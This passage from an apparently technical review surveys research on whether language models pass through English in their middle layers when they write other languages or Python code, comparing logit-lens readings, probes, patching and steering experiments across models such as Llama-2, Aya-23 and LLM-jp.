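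### Copying a word

The repetition task requires the model only to copy a word, without translating it. In Chinese, the detour through English was weaker on this task, and the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, or faster. In German, French and Russian, the probability of English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to understand the prompt to recognise that the task is copying, and that this understanding happens in the concept space.

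They attribute the Chinese exception to tokenisation. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. They argue that the detour through English is less pronounced when the vocabulary has a token for the whole word.

Their own results for Estonian fit this explanation badly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, so Estonian should have shown a strong detour through English. But on the copying task it behaved most like Chinese, and its probability was already higher than that of English in the intermediate layers. Something other than tokenisation must have contributed, at least in the 7B model, the only one they ran this test on. When the same model translated into Estonian, English came first as usual.

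### Whole sentences

The detour through English might have occurred only because the prompts were lists of word pairs, which are an unusual kind of text. Wu and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. After layer 17, the English token was more probable until layer 31, near the end of the network.

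For *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four models write 720 sentences each and decoded the hidden states behind every word. When Llama-3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers before the model wrote them in French. The French words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

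To count such cases, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each word in its context, along with the English words the lens had decoded. GPT-4o picked the closest match and graded it from 1 to 5, and they counted a grade of 4 or 5 as passing through English. The Dutch "waarop" ("on which") counted because "how" was on the list, but "vaas" ("vase") did not because its best match was "vessel". When the models wrote Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Google's Gemma-2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya-23.

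These percentages come from a lenient test, which required only an English match among the decoded words, even if the lens gave the Mandarin word a higher probability in most layers. The study also could not classify words spelled the same in English and the output language, such as the Dutch "water". But leniency alone would not explain why nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23.

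This may be because grammatical words depend on the output language. French "du" combines "of" and "the", and the choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of a French noun, so an English intermediate step would help little. Programs contain many similar tokens, such as brackets and colons, whose form depends on the programming language, so the results for nouns may not apply to much of what a code model writes.

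Schut and colleagues concluded that models make their key decisions in a space close to English, partly because steering with English vectors worked best. Their lens results alone fit equally well with the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

Results for grammatical words differ when the measure counts any such word rather than one particular word. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, and added up the probabilities of all grammatical words that exist only in English at each layer. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33.

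The paper interprets this as a default to English and the Latin alphabet, which the model adopts before it settles on the target language. This is compatible with the finding that "du" and "le" have no English precursor, because the model can make English function words in general more probable without translating the next word. The source text here was also English, which may have strengthened the default. Llama-2 70B showed a hint of the same pattern when translating from German to Chinese. When Wendler and colleagues mapped its hidden states and tokens, the states passed through a cluster of English words, not just the translation of the right answer.

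Some middle-layer readings are neither English nor in the script of the output. In *RomanLens* (2025), Llama-2 13B outputs the Ukrainian word for "good" in Cyrillic, but layers 20 to 29 show pieces of Ukrainian words in Latin letters, including `bro` from "dobro". Wendler and colleagues' matched pairs would not count such a piece toward either language. A method based on English word lists might count `bro` as English, because it is also an English word.

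### Models with other training data

None of these tests shows whether the middle layers favour English because of something about the language or because it dominated the training data. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of languages, using 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, the middle layers favoured English even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which they describe as dominated by Chinese, English text decoded to Chinese in the middle layers and to English only near the end.

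They found no clear latent language in BLOOM, whose training data was more evenly divided among languages. The tokens closest to its middle states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, BLOOM's hidden states were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can apparently share meaning between languages without having states that resemble words in any of them. The failure to find a latent language is weaker evidence, because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, as Belrose and colleagues had found, and could have missed one.

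Japanese allows a closer comparison, because three models of the same size (13 billion parameters) have very different training histories. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 with Swallow, which is Llama-2 after further training on mostly Japanese text, and with LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese together from the start. The table shows which language their middle layers favoured on cloze tasks in three languages.

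| Model | Training text | Japanese task | French task | Chinese task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | both, English more | both, English more |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | Japanese | English | Japanese |

The test used 166 words, many of which consist of several tokens. Zhong and colleagues calculated each word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. A two-token word whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, gets 0.4. This method covers more vocabulary than testing only single-token words, but it puts languages whose words split into more tokens at a disadvantage. The researchers also chose Japanese and Chinese words that are written with different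 characters, so that a Chinese answer would not look Japanese.

LLM-jp's results for French and Chinese are the most informative, because neither language was in its reported training mixture. Its middle layers favoured English when it wrote French, and favoured Japanese when it wrote Chinese. So it had two latent languages and used whichever was closer to the output language.

Swallow shows that a language's overall share of the training text is a poor predictor of how visible it is in the middle layers. The model was made by training Llama-2, originally trained on two trillion tokens, on another 100 billion. Japanese made up only about 4% of the combined text and English about 86%, yet Japanese was clearly visible in Swallow's middle layers. Recent training seems to have more influence than its share of the total would suggest.

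The latent language may also affect the answer itself. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese when the Japanese school year starts, its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp did not favour "nine" first. The example doesn't prove that English words caused the error, since Llama-2's training data will also have contained far more about American schools than about Japanese ones.

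Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to eight models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four began as English-centred models and were trained further in their specialist language. On cloze tasks in that language, their middle layers used both languages, but most relied mainly on English. The other four learned two or more languages from the start and relied mainly on their specialist language. The exception was Lucie, a French model, which sometimes gave English words more probability. The researchers suspect this is because some of the English test words are also French words.

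For two of these models, the latent language is hard to predict from the share of each language in the training data. Claire was further trained only on French, but French had a low probability in its middle layers during translation tasks. Jais was trained on 59% English and 29% Arabic, yet the authors count it among the models that mainly used the language they specialize in, which for Jais is Arabic. The Arabic result is less certain than the others because GPT-4 translated the test words and the authors could not check the translations. Baichuan-2's developer has not disclosed the model's shares of English and Chinese, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

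In translation, the models with balanced training sometimes passed through more than one latent language rather than a fixed pivot. A language close to the source became probable first, then one close to the target, and finally the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade".

### Many languages at once

Cohere's Aya-23 supports 23 languages, and its developers describe its training data as balanced. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Aya-23 8B with Llama-3.1 8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks between 13 languages. They measured the area under each language's probability curve across the layers, so a language scored high if it was probable in many layers.

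When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was not part of the task. English dominated in Llama-3.1 until the final layers, while Chinese dominated most layers of its Chinese adaptation. Across all the tasks, Aya-23's curves differed significantly from Llama's for German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian.

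English was still the strongest latent language in Aya-23. We can't tell from the English-to-Chinese example whether English served as a pivot, because it was already the input language. The Japanese result is also uncertain, because Chinese and Japanese share characters and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that the two languages' word lists probably still overlap somewhat. The output language had more influence than the input language. Its presence changed the curves significantly for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language.

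Schut and colleagues also found the least English in Aya-23 (the 35B version). They suggested that the differences between their models might come from multilingual training or from model size, with smaller models using more English. Size alone can't explain the differences, because Aya-23 used less English than Llama-3.1 70B, which has twice as many parameters.

The kind of multilingual text may matter as well as the amount. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared a model trained only on parallel data (texts paired with their translations) with one trained on ordinary multilingual text. On a Chinese cloze task, both passed through a phase dominated by English, but English was generally more probable in the model trained on parallel data. Parallel data may teach a model to connect other languages to English rather than replace English with them in its middle layers.

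Training a model to follow instructions seems to matter less. Bayazit and colleagues found that it caused little systematic shift in latent languages, although they had expected a shift toward English because instruction data is often mostly English. They found much larger changes during pretraining. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies more recent models that reason at length before answering, and finds that their internal predictions still develop in much the same way across languages and broadly align with English.

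### Is English necessary?

Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of the training mixture, because Llama-2, BLOOM and Aya-23 also differ in tokenizer, size and design. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models that differed mainly in their data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The tokenizers for all the models were built from text divided evenly among languages.

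Instead of the logit lens, the study used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder breaks the layer's work into many features, each of which is active on certain inputs. The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of text sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. The rescaled score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all of them. In every mixture, the scores were highest in the middle layers. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

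A shared middle region therefore doesn't require a dominant language, English or otherwise, at least in models of this size. English still affects what that region contains. As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared representation a "pivot language", though it isn't made of readable words. Their results fit a concept space that moves toward English when English is common in training.

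Together with the reversal in Baichuan-2 and the Japanese readings in LLM-jp, this is good evidence that English has no special role in itself. The middle layers generally lean toward languages that are well represented in training, especially recent training, and close to the language of the output. The dominant training language does not fully explain the results, since Swallow favoured Japanese more than its share of the training data would predict, LLM-jp switched between two languages according to the output, and Aya-23 used several at once.

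No single programming language dominates a code model's training data, so the data resembles LLM-jp's mixture more than Llama-2's. If the same generalisation holds for code, a model should not always pass through Python before writing another language. It might lean toward C++ before writing Rust and toward JavaScript before writing TypeScript, with English present throughout because it makes up so much of the remaining text.

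## Is that English used by the model, or produced by the measurement?

Most of the evidence for English in the middle layers comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to states that the matrix never receives in normal use. The English could therefore come from the lens rather than the model. The hidden states could also contain English that the later layers don't use. Other ways of reading the same states can test the first possibility, and interventions can test the second.

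A short calculation shows how the lens could produce English by itself. Split each hidden state $h$ into the average state over many inputs, $m$, and a remainder, $d$. If we ignore normalisation, the scores split the same way:

$$Uh = Um + Ud$$

The term $Um$ is the same for every prompt. If the average state lies closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones, this term raises English scores relative to Chinese scores on every prompt. Anisotropy means that the average makes up a large part of each state. If the term gave an English word 2 points more than its Chinese translation, and both words fit the rest of the state equally well, the English word would get 88% and the Chinese word 12%.

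But a constant head start for English words can't explain why the lens shows the right one. When Llama-2 is about to write the Chinese for "flower", the lens shows "flower" rather than some other common English word, so the information about which word to show must come from the rest of the state. The lens also doesn't show English in every model. Baichuan-2's middle layers decode to Chinese. It is still unclear whether the state contains the English word or only its meaning, with the average supplying the English.

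### Three readings of the same states

Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the method. Besides the logit lens and the tuned lens, they used a probe that ignores the vocabulary altogether. At each layer, they collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a Gaussian to them, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. A new state then gets a probability for each language $\ell$ according to how well it fits that language's cloud:

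$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

The toy model from earlier shows how the probes can disagree. Its middle state was (1.5, 0.5, 5), which the lens decoded as the English `until`. Suppose the third coordinate tracks the language of the input, with Rust files clustered around 5 and English text around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two clusters are otherwise alike, the state is about 268,000 times as probable under the Rust cluster. The state can therefore decode to an English word and still be classified as Rust, with no mistake in either reading.

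Bayazit and colleagues compared up to twelve models and ranked them by accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages. Llama-2 7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23 8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the base models, 53.1%. On 16,146 translation prompts that didn't involve English, the lens often gave English words a fairly high probability in Llama-2. The probability was lower in Aya-23 and lowest in Apertus.

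They then used 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. The questions have no single correct next word, so they generated short continuations from the middle-layer states and ran a language classifier on them. The logit lens produced much more English than the clouds, especially between half and three-quarters of the way through the network. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the clouds already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both methods gave English little probability.

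The cloud readings still showed some English. In Aya-23, the share of states that fitted the English cloud best rose markedly for some layers and then fell. In Llama-2, some states fitted English best and others fitted a third language. The probes also disagreed throughout training, in ten saved versions each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, which covered 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens.

Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which reading is right, and conclude that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". The clouds can't rule out an intermediate step in English, because the researchers fitted them to ordinary text in each language. A state that merely retains the language of the question will fit that language's cloud, whatever else the state contains.

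### When compression removes the language

The clouds also depend on how the hidden states were compressed. Before fitting the clouds, Bayazit and colleagues kept only as many directions as they needed to preserve 98% of the variation. Holmström and colleagues tested a closely related method with the same threshold and found that the compression can discard the information about language.

One study compared four measures of how much a model shares between languages, using 21 models and 1,012 sentences in ten languages. The first, λ, is the fraction of tokens whose compressed representations fit another language's cluster better than their own. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) uses the uncompressed representations and measures how much the languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of distances among sentences in one language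 with the pattern among their translations in another. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures how similarly individual neurons respond to a sentence and its translation.

As an outside check, the researchers trained each model further on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. A model that shares more between languages should do better on this test.

| Model | λ | ILO | Transfer score | Directions kept |
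|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 3,477 |

By λ, XGLM shares as little as OPT, whose training text was mostly English, yet XGLM transfers almost as well as BLOOM. All the models with a high λ kept just two directions at the layer where λ peaked, and a classifier could not identify the language from those two alone. If the clouds for ten languages are indistinguishable, about nine in ten tokens will fit another language's cloud better than their own by chance. Qwen3-8B's λ of 0.90 is therefore about what the method would give if the kept directions carried no information about the language, whether or not the model shares anything.

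Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for λ and 0.14 for CKA. Only the ILO result held up when the researchers compared models within the same family. They recommend ILO for that reason, but they don't regard it as a validated measure of sharing.

This complicates Bayazit and colleagues' finding that language estimates from the clouds became much less certain in the early layers of Llama-2 and Aya-23. They interpreted the uncertainty as languages mixing, but a collapse onto two uninformative directions could also cause it. Their result for later layers is safer, because the clouds indicated the question's language there, which would have been impossible if compression had removed that information. The two studies have no models in common, so they don't show how serious the problem is in Llama-2 or Aya-23. Holmström and colleagues' findings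 cast doubt on one alternative to the logit lens, but they don't make the lens more trustworthy, because the study didn't test it.

### A concept in a different language

Interventions avoid some of these problems because the outcome is text the model writes. Dumas and colleagues copied a hidden state into Llama-2. Doing this at middle layers switched the output from Chinese to Italian, but the concept changed only when they did it at later layers.

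They used a patchscope, which reads a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt, to check at which layers the concept becomes available. That prompt consisted of repeated items, such as "king king", which encourages the model to repeat whatever comes last. The model's later layers then decode the state, so the method doesn't apply the final matrix to a middle-layer state. The results agreed with those of the original experiment.

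The improvement from averaging a concept's states over several languages is strong evidence against a separate representation in each language, but weaker evidence against English as a pivot. If Llama-2 converted every language's word for "book" into the English word, the states would all contain that English word, and averaging would preserve it. The experiment shows that languages share something in the middle layers, but the shared part could still be English.

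### English before meaning

*Language Defaults Before Content* describes a way to separate the English from the meaning. The researchers looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the model's state at the last token of the well-translated prompt into the badly translated prompt, one layer at a time.

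They repeated this with three controls. One used a state from a different sentence, and another used the average state over all the good prompts. The third kept the original state and added the difference between the averages for the good and bad prompts. If a control works as well as the state from the right sentence, the effect can't depend on what the sentence means.

In six comparisons, the good prompt asked for English. The researchers scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a correct English translation. A state from the right sentence raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, while a state from the wrong sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. The averages worked about equally well, and between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the comparison. At layer 16, the copied state made the model write in English but had no measurable effect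 on the content.

The meaning followed one layer later. When both prompts asked for the same language, a state from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points at layer 17, while one from the wrong sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The same thing happened on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Between layers 16 and 17, accuracy rose from 22% to 71% with the right state but stayed at about the 25% expected from guessing with the wrong one.

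The order was the same in two other models, although the English effect built up more gradually in Llama-3.1:

| Model | Layers | English takes effect | Meaning takes effect | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The good prompts in the six patching comparisons asked for English, so the results show only that a request for English takes effect by layer 16. They don't by themselves prove the paper's interpretation of the early signal as a default.

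Part of the evidence for a default comes from requests for other languages. With Chinese or Hindi instead of Khmer as the language requested in the good prompt, the output switched mostly at layers 22 to 24, and in fewer than half the cases. With Swedish instead of Nynorsk, only 12% of outputs switched. If layer 16 carried whichever language was requested, these requests should have switched the output there too. The other evidence is the rise in English function words in the middle layers during translation into Nynorsk, but that result comes from the logit lens, the method in dispute.

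Well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet belong to the same early group as English, so the alphabet may partly explain the default. This fits the early switch to Italian that Dumas and colleagues saw, though they used a different model and studied single words.

A default to English would explain the lens readings without any translation into English. From layer 17 onward, a hidden state would contain the meaning "flower" and, separately, a general setting for English. The lens scores the two together, so the English word "flower" gets the highest score. Like the constant term $Um$ in the objection to the lens, the English setting would not depend on the prompt's meaning, but it would also affect what the model writes.

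### Steering with English words

If the middle layers lean toward English, a steering vector made from English text might work better than one made from text in the output language. Schut and colleagues tested this with 72 words. For each word, they built five vectors, one per language, each from ten sentences. They then added the vectors to the activations of four models as the models continued open-ended prompts such as "They adopted a". An attempt succeeded if the continuation contained the word and was still coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing French, German, Dutch or Mandarin.

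Wu and colleagues found less of a difference when they steered the sentiment of Llama-3's text. They gave the model 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings and added the difference between its hidden states for "Good" and "Bad", or for the equivalent words in the language of the text. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones and didn't clearly harm fluency. In Spanish, perplexity (a measure of how unnatural text looks to a language model) was 7.35 without steering. With steering in one direction, it was 10.54 using Spanish words and 8.75 using English words, but results varied by more than 2 points from run to run.

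The two experiments had different criteria for success. In Wu's, almost any cheerful continuation counted as positive, whereas Schut and colleagues required a particular word. Schut and colleagues regard Wu's result as consistent with theirs. The quality of their vectors may also differ between languages, since English words split into fewer tokens. With Mixtral's tokenizer, the test words averaged 1.31 tokens in English and 3.52 in Mandarin.

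Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well. Wendler and colleagues had a less strict definition in mind, in which languages share a space that lies nearer to English. Such a space could easily make English vectors more effective. Suppose the English vector for "animal" is (1, 0.2) and the German one is (1, 0.8), where the first number represents the concept and the second represents what is specific to the language. After scaling both vectors to length 1, the concept part is 0.98 for English and 0.78 for German. At equal strength, the English vector therefore moves the model's activations about 25% further in the concept's direction, even though both languages share that direction.

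Another of their own experiments supports this kind of sharing. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada is" in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, the mixture should keep the answer and change only the language:

$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}$$

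Accuracy on such questions stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. We would also expect a shared fact and a preference for English if English were a default.

### The opposite of small in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It uses circuit tracing, which breaks a model's computation into features and traces how they affect each other.

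The explanation was much the same in all three languages. Features that don't depend on the language represent "small" and the request for an opposite, and together they lead to "large". Other features track the prompt's language and select the right word for the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* intervened on these parts one at a time, replacing "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the output changed accordingly.

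Lindsey and colleagues do, however, describe English as mechanistically privileged in Claude, a kind of default among the output languages. Their work does not rely on the logit lens, and it supports both the separation of concept and language that Dumas and colleagues found and the default that *Language Defaults Before Content* proposes.

The results in this literature seem to conflict mostly because the methods measure different things. The logit lens shows which words a state most resembles, and the clouds show which language's text it resembles. Patching tests what a state can change, and steering tests which vectors are effective. A model with shared concepts and an English default could produce nearly all of these results. The lens would show English words, the clouds could still identify the input language, patching would transfer concepts between languages, and steering with English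 vectors would work at least as well as steering with vectors from other languages.

One disagreement is harder to explain this way. The Anthropic study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more between languages than smaller models do, but Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more language-specific representations. Schut and colleagues' evidence is weaker on this point because their four models also differed in training data.

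### Readable but perhaps unused

In transliteration, too, the lens shows an intermediate form that may not be an intermediate step. For *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite words in another script without translating them. When Llama-2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, layers 20 to 40 decoded to pieces of the word in Latin letters, such as `ka` and `adu`. Neither the input nor the output used the Latin alphabet. The pattern appeared in all five models, but the researchers treat it as showing what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

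They looked for causes in the attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from other tokens. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on the same Hindi text in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the output of individual heads from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of five heads between layers 20 and 30 at every token made the model answer in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts written in Latin letters. Copying them only at the first token worked on 36% of prompts, and copying five random heads never worked.

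Switching to Latin letters was harder. The same five heads caused the switch on 77% of prompts with continuous copying, but on only 4% with copying at the first token alone. Yet when the researchers switched off the ten most influential heads, 20% of the Devanagari answers changed to Latin letters, and no Latin answers changed to Devanagari. The model seems to fall back on Latin script when nothing selects another script, which resembles the English default.

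None of this shows that the model needs `ka` and `adu` to write the Devanagari. The experiments changed the choice of script but not the romanised pieces. To test whether the model needs those pieces, a researcher would have to remove the Latin spelling from the middle layers while keeping the sound of the word, then see whether transliteration failed.

*Language Defaults Before Content* has a clearer example of information that is easy to read but has little effect. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between prompts asking for related languages, such as Nynorsk and Swedish. But changing the features they had linked to those languages did not switch the output language, and copying the whole state switched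 it in only 6% to 7% of cases.

The switch to English showed the opposite pattern. At layers 15 and 16, 50 features captured only about half of the relevant direction, and changing selected features left the share of English output at 0% to 5%. But adding the full direction as a single vector produced English in most cases. The researchers made changes only at the last token, so the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish may still depend on information stored at other tokens.

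## What appears in the middle layers when a model writes Python?

When Llama-2 is partway through a Python program, its middle layers often decode to an English word that would continue the thought in ordinary prose. Wu and colleagues found this in a study that also tested Chinese Wikipedia text. The Python result is harder to interpret than the Chinese one because most of Python's vocabulary is English.

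### One loop, layer by layer

One of their examples is a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list lie closer together than a given threshold. It compares every number with every other, using one loop inside another. The text stops near the end of the second line:

```
for idx, elem in enumerate(numbers):
    for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers
```

The program continues with `):` and then `if idx != idx2:`, which keeps the program from comparing a number with itself. The model has to predict the closing bracket from the hidden state at the last `numbers`.

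In the middle layers, the token `except` stands out. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model is heading toward an English continuation like "for each element in numbers, except if it is equal to idx". Python needs a bracket at this point, so `except` can't come next in the program. But it fits the purpose of the condition on the next line, which the model has not written yet. In the last layers, the state moves toward the Python token, and the model does not output `except`.

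Closing brackets generally seem to become the top prediction late. When Miller and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B, which also has 32 layers, three or four missing brackets became the top prediction only in the final layers, even later than the `))` described earlier. They traced part of the computation to two attention heads, in layers 27 and 30, that track how many brackets have already been closed. The head in layer 30 promotes the number still missing, while the one in layer 27 promotes exactly two, even when the line needs three. If Llama-2 works similarly, `except` may lead in the middle layers partly because the bracket does not yet score highly.

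Memorization may also play a part. The loop matches the published solution to the first exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021, and Llama-2 could have seen it in training. A model that has memorized the solution could represent the upcoming condition without working out that the program needs one.

### Commas in lists

To see how common such readings are, Wu and colleagues ran two larger tests on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises. One test covered lists. After `[1.0, 2.0,` the program continues with `3.0`, but the middle layers decode to `and`, as if the model were about to write "1, 2 and 3".

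The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-2 at all 6,923 commas inside lists, including those in the exercises' test cases. On average, the middle layers gave `and` a higher probability than the token that actually came next, while the final layers gave `and` a lower one. The researchers also measured `or` and `not` as baselines, and both stayed below `and`.

The comparison with the next token favours `and`, because `and` is one fixed word and the next item in a list is often hard to guess. Suppose a middle layer gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.08 and gives `and` 0.15. Then `and` is more probable than whichever digit comes next, even though the digits together have 0.80. A fairer test would compare `and` with the total probability of everything that could be a list item.

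The baselines have a weakness too, since "and" is far more common in English than "or" or "not". It may lead only because the lens is biased toward it, as it was toward "agent" in the sentence experiments. The researchers could have checked this by subtracting the average for "and" at other points in the same programs where it wouldn't appear in an English sentence, such as after an opening bracket.

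Many list items are numbers, and the study found no clear preference for English number words over numerals. In 1,123 arithmetic expressions such as `8=5+`, the answer had similar probabilities as a numeral (`3`) and as an English word ("three") until about layer 25, after which the numeral became more likely. The English seen at the commas may therefore be limited to the word that links the items, and be weak evidence of English in the items themselves.

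### The name before the value

In the other test, Wu and colleagues examined whether Llama-2 represents the name of a function argument before it predicts the value. A function's definition names each argument, and a call supplies its value. Python's `sum`, for example, names its first argument `iterable`, and the call `sum([4, 7])` gives it the value `[4, 7]`.

They collected every call in MBPP outside the test cases and looked up the argument names, either in Python itself or in the function's definition in the same program. They dropped arguments named `obj` or `object`, which are uninformative, and those whose value was the same as the name, leaving 540 arguments. For each one, they read the hidden state just before the argument, at the opening parenthesis or the comma, and compared how close it was to the name and to the value.

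The name was closer in the early and middle layers, and the value was closer only in the final layers. Wu and colleagues add that the name usually appears nowhere in the text the model has read. Copying from the function's definition therefore can't explain most cases.

But a comparison between two tokens always ranks one higher, even when both have a negligible probability. If an early layer gives an argument's name a probability of 0.00004 and its value 0.00002, the name ranks higher. The name's lead in the early layers is suspicious, because the same researchers could not read Chinese or English words above chance in the early layers of Llama-3. Names are words, whereas values are often numbers, brackets or quotation marks, so a lens that tends to give words higher probabilities would favour the names in every layer. Comparing each name with the name of an unrelated argument would remove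 that advantage.

The researchers also considered comparing whole functions with their English descriptions, as they had compared English sentences with Chinese ones, but found the correspondence too loose to show up as similar hidden states. We would expect similar states if the model translated through English, so this is slight evidence against that idea, though the researchers give no figures.

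### What the `range` experiment changed

Both tests show only what the hidden states resemble, but in the `range` experiment described earlier, adding "start" minus "end" changed the code the model wrote. Up to 67% of the `range(end)` calls became `range(0, end)`.

Wu and colleagues changed the model's state at only one position, where it chooses the first argument. The steering had to change only that choice. Once the model had written `0`, the comma and the original bound could follow from the visible text, since a loop over `range(0)` would do nothing.

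The edited programs also do what they did before, because `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` both produce the numbers 0 to 4. The experiment is good evidence that the later layers can use this direction to choose between two ways of writing a call, but it provides no evidence that Llama-2 works out in English what the loop should do.

The model always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the result. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change an output, and testing a vector of the same length made from two unrelated words would show how much of the effect depends on "start" and "end". Wu and colleagues left out Llama-3 because it usually writes `range(0, end)` unprompted, and they saw no clear way to steer it toward the short form. An obvious test is to add the reverse vector, "end" minus "start", which should remove the zero if the direction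 determines which argument comes first.

### English or Python?

Even if the middle layers represent `and` and `start`, and the later layers use them, these words could be Python rather than English. Python has 35 keywords, and all but five (`async`, `def`, `del`, `elif` and `nonlocal`) are also in an English dictionary. The shared words include the word under test, `and`, its two baselines, `or` and `not`, and `except`, which Python uses to handle errors.

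Python's grammar helps to separate the two readings, because a word can be in the language without being allowed at a given point.

| Decoded token | Position | Use in English | Can it come next in Python? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `and` | after a comma in a list | introduces the last item | no |
| `or` | after a comma in a list | introduces the last alternative | no |
| `not` | after a comma in a list | rules something out | yes, as in `[1, not x]` |
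| `except` | after `enumerate(numbers` | introduces an exception | no |
| `start` | after `range(` | names the beginning | yes, as a variable |

After a comma, `and` scores highest of the three words in the middle layers, as it would in an English list. If these layers were predicting legal Python, `not` would be the best of the three. Similarly, `except` makes sense at that point only with its English meaning. The English reading is therefore better for `and` and `except`, unless the lens is simply favouring common words.

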